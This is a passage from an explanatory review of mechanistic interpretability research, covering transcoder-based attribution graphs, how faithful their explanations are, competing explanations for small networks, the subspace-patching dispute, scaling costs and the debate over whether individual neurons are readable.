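The choice of transcoder also affects which steps a graph can show. Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths than per-layer ones (2.3 steps on average instead of 3.7), partly by merging repeated features.

The repetition seems to serve a purpose. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that later layers write new information at a larger magnitude instead of erasing the old. Normalisation then makes the old information relatively faint, so the model has to keep amplifying "Copenhagen" if later layers are to use it. Showing this repeated amplification as one feature avoids broken paths, which occur in per-layer graphs when one layer's transcoder has no feature for a step.

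But merging can also hide steps that do more than repeat earlier ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature. Features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful on this prompt.

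However, per-layer transcoders did not clearly do better in the perturbation tests. Their changes matched the direction of the original model's changes about as well. Their normalised error was smaller one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions the errors then built up slightly faster.

### A two-step circuit turned into a lookup table

With a language model, nobody knows the true mechanism to compare the graphs with. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) avoids this problem with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP has four neurons:

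$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP then has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

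The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both MLPs perfectly. But it did so by learning a lookup table, and none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote directly to the outputs of both MLPs. Another four detected equal pairs and corrected the outputs.

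We can write one such entry as $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which is 1 for the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 for the other 15 inputs. The sum of four such features, one for each correct combination, gives $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. A graph would connect the inputs directly to the answer, without the intermediate step.

If we set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to 0 before the second MLP reads them, the original network always gives 0, but the lookup table still gives the right answer because it never used those values. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn a second-layer feature that read the four intermediate values.

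An unfamiliar input can also distinguish the two mechanisms, even though they agree on every training input. Let $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. In the original network, $e$ is 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so $i$ is 1. All four lookup features of the form above are 0, so they give an answer of 0.

### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

The sparsity penalty helps explain why training produced the lookup table. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, copying the network's own steps takes three active features, for $e$, $g$ and $i$, while the lookup table uses only one.

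The penalty also favors features that write to many layers, because it measures a feature's size by the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features of length 1 have a total length of $N$. For four layers, the lengths are 2 and 4. The tanh in the penalty changes the exact amounts, but one feature with four outputs still adds less to the penalty than four features.

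The researchers suggest removing this advantage by adding up the lengths for each layer separately. In one informal trial on Qwen 3, doing so made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread across layers.

A lookup table may be impractical for larger tasks. To check ten pairs of inputs instead of two, it would need $2^{10}$, or 1,024, features for the correct combinations, while the two-step method would need only 21 neurons. But only one of the 1,024 features would be active for any correct input, so the sparsity penalty would still favour the table. The limited number of features would prevent a transcoder from using such a table, but one with millions of features could have room for many common phrases and facts.

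The evidence that this happens in language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while their per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs all layers contributed about equally.

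Shortcuts would produce both patterns, but so would harmless merging of repeated features. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from different teams, so other differences in training may have contributed.

A more specific example is Gemma's prediction of "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs and features that promote forms of "sell". The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, so they aren't specific to the licence. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead.

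The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph, where the prediction looks like pure memorisation. If the per-layer graph is right, the model combines general grammar with some memorised text. Steering shows that the verb features can affect the prediction, which supports this account but doesn't show how much they contributed to the original prediction. The researchers accept that the per-layer graph might be the misleading one.

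### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even with a better tool than transcoders, researchers might still find more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation would rule out all but one candidate. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

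The researchers first ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when they swapped in values from other inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons.

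A simpler, invented network shows how two algorithms can both pass. XOR is true if $x$ OR $y$ is true but $x$ AND $y$ is not. It is also true if only $x$ is true or only $y$ is true. Suppose a network has neurons for all four of these conditions and computes

$$\text{output} = (\text{OR} - \text{AND}) + (\text{only } x + \text{only } y),$$

with any output above ½ meaning "true". The full network gives 2 when XOR is true and 0 when it is false. Either pair of neurons gives 1 and 0 by itself, so each is a perfect sub-network with its own algorithm. The network actually uses both.

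In the experiments, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had only one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had only one by the second. The sub-network counts are lower limits because the researchers skipped the largest sub-networks.

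Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation. They can also count two sub-networks separately if one has an extra neuron that doesn't affect the answer. These numbers therefore don't mean that a network has 910,000 different algorithms. The more important finding is that clearly different algorithms passed the same test with perfect scores.

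The researchers found some evidence that more demanding training reduces the number of possible explanations. When they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, the number fell between one gate and four, then did not change significantly. Language models have to do far more than four tasks, which might leave fewer explanations, but they also have far more parts, which might allow more.

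The problem persisted in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 sub-networks that worked. The researchers couldn't search the earlier layers, so this shows that there are many ways to complete the computation but doesn't give a count for the whole network. They accept that results from such models may not apply to large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

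Méloux and colleagues also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may likewise accept any explanation that works. That answer is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model reached "Austin" through Texas, because they are asking about the intermediate step itself.

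Stricter tests could rule out some candidate explanations. In the invented XOR network, each pair of neurons can do the task alone, but removing the other pair halves the output. An explanation that mentions only one pair doesn't explain that drop. Méloux and colleagues favour a stricter test drawn from work on causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of a model's states or give a causal reason for leaving some out.

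### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued in 2023 and early 2024 about whether a successful intervention identifies the model's own mechanism. The dispute concerned a form of activation patching that changes only one direction in a layer's activity. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ are the activity on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

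$$\mathbf{h}_B + \big(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_B\big)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Distributed alignment search trains $\mathbf{v}$ so that the patch changes the output in a chosen way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can produce this change by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

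Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore always equals $x$ and comes from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the second value would change the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Copying the third value from the run on 5 would have produced the same output, but this patch doesn't change the third value. Instead, it gives the second a value it never has in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion.

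They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. A trained direction in one MLP seemed to carry the positions of the names, because patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, patching it reduced the difference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP did not reduce the difference. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced it by 140.7%, or by 127.5% after the same removal. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

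Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a direction is not suspicious just because it partly overlaps with activity the next weights ignore, since ordinary inputs also produce such activity. When they applied the removal test to the third value in the toy network, which does carry the input, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test seemed to reject a correct explanation.

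Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and the 1.8 comes from using it at this reduced length. If we restore it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, the hidden values become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5 again. Rescaling removes the discrepancy here, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the discrepancy larger. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction as artificial in the toy example, because a change of coordinates can swap the directions' roles.

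The language-model evidence depends partly on which measure is used. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter even if it can't change the answer alone.

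The two groups' measurements agree closely. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore conclude that the information about name positions is mainly in the residual stream. They disagree about whether a weaker effect elsewhere is misleading or shows what the model can really be made to do.

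The same distinction applies to attribution graphs. Extreme values, like those in the Dallas experiment on Gemma, may change the answer by activating routes that contribute little when the model processes ordinary text.

### Choosing between explanations

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation, and they ask why one extra neuron should rule out an entirely different one. In the Boolean network, preferring few active features led to the wrong mechanism.

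Correct predictions on new cases are better evidence. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others. They criticise an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only insert one particular answer. The equivalent test for an attribution graph is to fix the labels and groups on some prompts, predict the effects of interventions on others, and count both successes and failures.

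New inputs can't separate every pair of mechanisms, though. Two networks could both multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the schoolbook method, and only interventions on their intermediate values would tell them apart. Interventions are most useful when the competing explanations predict different results, as when we set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to 0. Using values that occur in ordinary runs also helps, so that the test doesn't create a route the model doesn't normally use.

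How much of this testing is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for. The lookup table is enough to predict the Boolean network's answers perfectly if the inputs are only ever 1 and −1, but working out what the network does when $a$ is 2, or which neuron to change to correct an error, requires the two-step account.

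## What gets harder as models and prompts grow?

Researchers could check every input of the Boolean network because there were only 16. Four things make such checks impractical for language models: more layers and neurons, longer prompts, more transcoder features, and questions about more complicated behaviour. These often occur together, but they make different parts of tracing harder. For instance, a longer prompt doesn't make a transcoder harder to train, and a very deep model may still have a small graph for a ten-word sentence.

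### Longer prompts

The number of nodes in an attribution graph grows roughly in proportion to the prompt, but the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. An edge between two features has to run from an earlier layer to a later one, and from a token to itself or to a later token. If every layer has about the same number of active features, roughly a quarter of the ordered pairs of $n$ features meet both conditions:

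$$\text{possible edges} \approx \frac{n^2}{4}.$$

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features on an average token, which gives these totals:

| Tokens in the prompt | Active features | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,350 | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 23,500 | 138 million |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 14 billion |
| 12,374 (average GAIA2 input) | 2.9 million | 2.1 trillion |

Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges, which is consistent with the top row. The other rows are only calculations, which assume that tokens in long prompts have as many active features as tokens in short ones.

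Computing time grows as well. Finding all the edges into one node takes one backward pass, so the GAIA2 input needs about 1,240 times as many passes as the ten-token prompt. Each pass also covers about 1,240 times as much text, so the full graph takes at least 1.5 million times as much computation. Researchers avoid most of this by computing edges only for the nodes that seem most influential. Token attribution has a similar problem. Integrated gradients, for example, took ten hours on one long answer.

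It is less clear how much harder the graphs become to read. Even after pruning, they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret at once. Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would leave 23,500 nodes, but the rate may not hold, because one output may depend on only a few parts of a long text. The graph for the word "Wait", which a reasoning model wrote about 1,100 tokens into its work, was still readable, but this is only one example.

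Long prompts also make the nodes harder to label. People usually label a feature or neuron by looking at the words around the point where it is active. *ADAG*, which builds graphs from neurons, tests how much of a neuron's activity those words explain by tracing the strongest activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to earlier tokens. The preceding eight tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of it depended on text further back.

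A neuron can also have effects far from where it is active. In the model's first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. A label based on the words near where such a neuron is active could miss both what activated it and what it did. The passages in this experiment had at most 128 tokens, so the results don't show how much worse the problem becomes over thousands of tokens.

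### Deeper models

Model size mainly affects the cost of the substitute for the MLPs. In a cross-layer transcoder with $L$ layers, features in the first layer write to $L$ MLP outputs, those in the second to $L-1$, and so on. The number of decoder matrices is therefore

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

The transcoder for the 18-layer research model had only 17 layers, because the model's first layer has no MLP. It needed 153 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders for each layer would have needed 17. For an 80-layer model, the same design would need 3,240 decoder matrices, compared with 80 for separate transcoders.

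The number of weights also depends on how many features there are. If they are equally common in every layer, a cross-layer feature writes to $(L+1)/2$ layers on average. Take an invented model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,000 numbers. Ten million features would need

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 40.5 \times 8{,}000 = 3.24 \text{ trillion}$$

decoder weights, about 46 times as many weights as a 70-billion-parameter language model has. With per-layer transcoders, the same number of features would need 80 billion.

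The published estimates of training time are for much smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 takes 210 processor-hours at 2 billion parameters and 3,844 at 9 billion. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters and its proposed transcoder has 2.5 times as many features, but training takes about 18 times as many processor-hours. With the work divided perfectly among 64 processors, the larger job would take about two and a half days. Researchers train the transcoder once for each model and can then use it on any number of prompts.

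Transcoders that need fewer weights per feature may be good enough. In their joint overview, Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with roughly the same number of weights in each. The model has 12 layers, so a cross-layer feature needs one encoder vector and an average of 6.5 decoder vectors, while a per-layer feature needs only one of each. The cross-layer transcoder could therefore have only about a quarter as many features.

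The cross-layer transcoder still had higher replacement scores, but the researchers say the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. They tried adding a simple linear connection to each per-layer transcoder, which should carry some information between layers with little extra computation. This reduced the reconstruction error but in most cases did not improve the replacement score on GPT-2. The GPT-2 model they tested has twelve layers, which is few by current standards. The extra computation that the cross-layer design needs grows with depth, so the best choice for a large model could be different.

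### More features, and narrower ones

Adding features to a transcoder improves most of the scores researchers use. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for their 18-layer model. As the number of features grew, the replacement model's predictions matched the original's more often and reconstruction errors fell. Larger transcoders would be the obvious solution if missing concepts were the only problem with small ones.

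But a larger transcoder can also divide a concept that a smaller one represented with a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. For twelve prompts that a model completes with "during", a small transcoder might have one feature that promotes the word and is active on all of them. A larger one might have separate features for "during" before wars, school terms and meals, with no single feature active on every prompt. Someone who read the twelve graphs separately could conclude that the model had several ways to predict the word. That might be true, but the graphs would look the same if the model had one mechanism and the transcoder had split it.

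Feature absorption, by contrast, leaves unexpected gaps in where a general feature is active. Suppose a "during" feature is active on eleven of the prompts but not on the twelfth, which mentions the Second World War. A feature for that war may already promote "during", so the general feature has nothing to add. The sparsity penalty favors this because only one feature has to be active instead of two. The label "promotes 'during'" would then seem correct on most examples but fail on the twelfth prompt for a reason unrelated to the model being studied.

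Lindsey and colleagues encountered this uncertainty when they studied rhymes. Models seemed to find a word that rhymes with "bent" by using features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. The model might combine several rough rules that together favour the right words, or the transcoder might have split a more precise rule into pieces. The researchers can't yet tell which.

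Arithmetic raises a similar problem. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. Adding features to the table could make its answers more accurate without making the helix easier to see.

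The number of transcoder features active at once matters separately from the total number. Training with very few active features may lose information that pruning could have kept. For GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, or 100 to 200 per token for a graph with 20 per token. More active features mean more edges to calculate, so a transcoder that gives a better final graph also takes more computation to use.

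### How large are the models that researchers have traced?

In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues were the first to try circuit analysis on a very large model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They studied how the model chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the answer's text. Activation patching and related methods worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that influenced the choice. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output.

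Explaining what those heads responded to was harder. Their queries and keys seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as second or third. When the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did. The methods scaled well for finding the important parts but not for understanding them. The study predates attribution graphs, so it can't show how transcoders would perform on a model of that size.

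Most later work with attribution graphs used smaller models. The replications in the joint overview covered models with up to about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers often found these models' behaviour less exciting than Haiku's. The circuit-tracer library supports models with up to 14 billion parameters. *ADAG* includes experiments on Qwen3 32B that use neurons and so need no transcoder. In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire traced connections between neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. All of these models are smaller than Chinchilla, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Haiku.

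There is evidence that circuit methods can run on models with tens of billions of parameters, but much less evidence about whether their explanations get worse with size. Comparing these studies wouldn't settle the question, since they used different tools and tasks. A fair test would apply the same method to models of several sizes from one family. Hanna and Ameisen did this for planning in Qwen-3 and found clearer evidence in the larger models, probably because those models were better at planning. In this respect, size can make tracing easier, because researchers can only trace an ability that the model has.

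### Searching for circuits in more complicated behaviour

There is no standard measure of how complex a behaviour is. One possible measure is the number of intermediate steps, and errors do build up along longer paths, as the replacement scores in an earlier section showed. But a behaviour can also be complex because many parts contribute to it, even if the path through each one is short. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" is a simple task, yet its circuit in GPT-2 small includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

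There are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so a computer that tested a billion per second would need more than $10^{26}$ years to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether better algorithms could always avoid such a search. They defined many versions of the circuit discovery problem for multi-layer perceptrons, including finding the smallest circuit that gives the right output by itself.

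They proved that many of these problems are intractable. Unless a widely accepted assumption in computer science is wrong, no algorithm can solve them for every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Some problems stay intractable even when certain properties of the network or circuit are small, and some can't be approximated efficiently with guaranteed accuracy. They also proved that some less ambitious questions about circuits are tractable.

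These theorems describe the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also intractable in general, but delivery companies plan good routes every day. The networks that make circuit discovery hard in a proof may be very different from trained networks. Rushing and Nanda observed that a few parts often have much larger effects than the rest. If so, simply ranking parts by their effect can find most of a circuit quickly. Researchers also seldom need the smallest possible circuit.

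The theorems still matter because nobody has proved that trained language models are easy cases. A fast method may find a circuit that passes its tests but miss a smaller or quite different one, and it may work well on one task but not on another. On the MIB benchmark, gradient methods find useful approximations for short tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody can check all the alternatives, so it is unknown how close those circuits are to the smallest ones.

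### Labelling graphs automatically

Human effort may be a tighter limit than computing time. If a researcher takes one to two hours to annotate one graph, 1,000 graphs take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about half a working year to a full one. Patel and colleagues reported that their automatic method costs 5 to 60 cents per graph, which comes to $50 to $600 for 1,000 graphs. The method succeeded on 97 of 100 graphs, but these came from questions where the researchers already knew the intermediate step.

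*ADAG* describes a different approach that doesn't group units by the passages on which they are active. For each neuron, it calculates how much every prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Two neurons belong together if both sets of numbers are similar. If $a$ is their similarity on the input side and $b$ their similarity on the output side, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is the harmonic mean

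$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Two neurons that respond to the same words but affect different outputs might have $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. An ordinary average would be 0.5, which makes them look moderately similar, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. The low score helps keep neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. When the researchers sorted neurons into 16 groups for questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within groups had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

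A language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another model predicts the group's numbers from each description alone. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. The table gives average scores for eight groups in the capitals task.

| Who wrote the description | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

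Overall, the automatic descriptions did as well as the human ones on inputs and better on outputs, but for the group that promotes "Austin", the human description scored 0.665 on inputs and the automatic one 0.437. *ADAG* keeps the best-scoring of several automatic descriptions, which probably gives it some advantage. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

The same method found groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributed to harmful medical advice, and changing their activity could steer the model. Unlike in the state capitals example, nobody knew the intermediate steps in advance, which makes this behaviour more like the cases where people would want to use tracing.

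### Are neurons readable after all?

Much of the cost described so far comes from training transcoders, which researchers adopted because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was largely mistaken.

Cammarata's argument starts with an image model, InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. He also retrained the model, improving its architecture but keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

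He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The inputs look unrelated to someone who sees only the end of this process.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

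He also returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had judged about 1.7% of them interpretable. According to the Hindustan Times, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about ±4 percentage points, so the definition of "one main meaning" matters more than the sample size. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a direct comparison. The two figures come from different models and use different standards.

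Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but says that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture (Hindustan Times). A neuron for pointed objects might be harmful only when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so labelling each neuron correctly would still leave most such combinations unexamined.

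*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, gives more detailed evidence, though from a single model. That model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

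The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles a specific description. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, as a share of the most the test could reverse.

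*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to represent two unrelated concepts if we look only at what activates it, but it adds the same word in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so tracing a fact still involves many neurons even if each one is readable.

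The number of parts also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

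| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group, inneratom-ai, also questions how far Goodfire's sparsity figure applies to the whole model. Goodfire left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would lower the share needed to 12%. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job, and its own results come from a forum post.

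Readable neurons would remove the need to train a transcoder, but the graphs would still be large. At 286,000 neurons per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2 trillion possible edges, roughly the same as the number between transcoder features for the 12,374-token input in the earlier table. This overstates the difficulty of explaining one output, because the neuron count includes all the neurons needed to keep the model's predictions accurate in general. *ADAG* discards neurons that contribute less than 0.5% of the total for the outputs it traces, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research organisation Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful.

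## Does explaining single outputs explain overall behaviour?

Every graph described so far explains one output on one prompt. Addition is a good test of whether such explanations lead to a general one, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues traced a single sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then ran them all.

### From one sum to ten thousand

The single prompt was "calc: 36+59=", the sum from the first section. One path in its graph looks up the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Two others estimate the sum, one more precisely than the other, and lead to features for sums near 92. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the last digit and an estimate accurate to within a few units are enough to give 95.

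The researchers tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for the final 6, it suppressed the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. They advise against reading much into the exact digits.

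The graph can't show what each feature responds to in general. On 36 + 59, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and a feature for "any sum ending in 5" are both active. Across all 10,000 prompts, the first should be active on 100 sums and the second on 1,000. Ameisen and colleagues therefore drew a 100-by-100 grid for each feature, with one square per sum, and marked where the feature was active. Diagonal stripes mean the feature responds to the total, while regularly spaced dots mean it responds to the last digits of both numbers.

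The grids showed three kinds of feature. Some respond to one of the two numbers, and others to properties of the sum. Lookup-table features come between these two kinds and respond to combinations of inputs, such as 6 and 9. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

Few other behaviours allow such a complete check. There are only a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. So for most questions, researchers have to generalise from a sample.

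### Why the model needs an intermediate step

The lookup-table features have a mathematical explanation. Suppose a feature at the "=" sign reads information that attention has copied from the two numbers. Its pre-activation is a sum of one term for each number, $f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$, and therefore

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number adds a fixed amount to the feature's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be above it too, and the feature will be active on a pair that doesn't add up to 5. No single feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and the replacement model needs a step in between. The same is true of ordinary neurons, which also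 apply a simple function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same 10,000 sums but began with how models represent numbers. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. In all three, they could approximate the residual stream at a number $a$ by

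$$h_a \approx C\left[\,a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right]^{T'} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $T'$ marks a column vector and $C$ is a fitted matrix. The list holds nine values, one for $a$ itself and a sine and cosine for each of the four periods. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and the researchers use the same word for this version with four circles.

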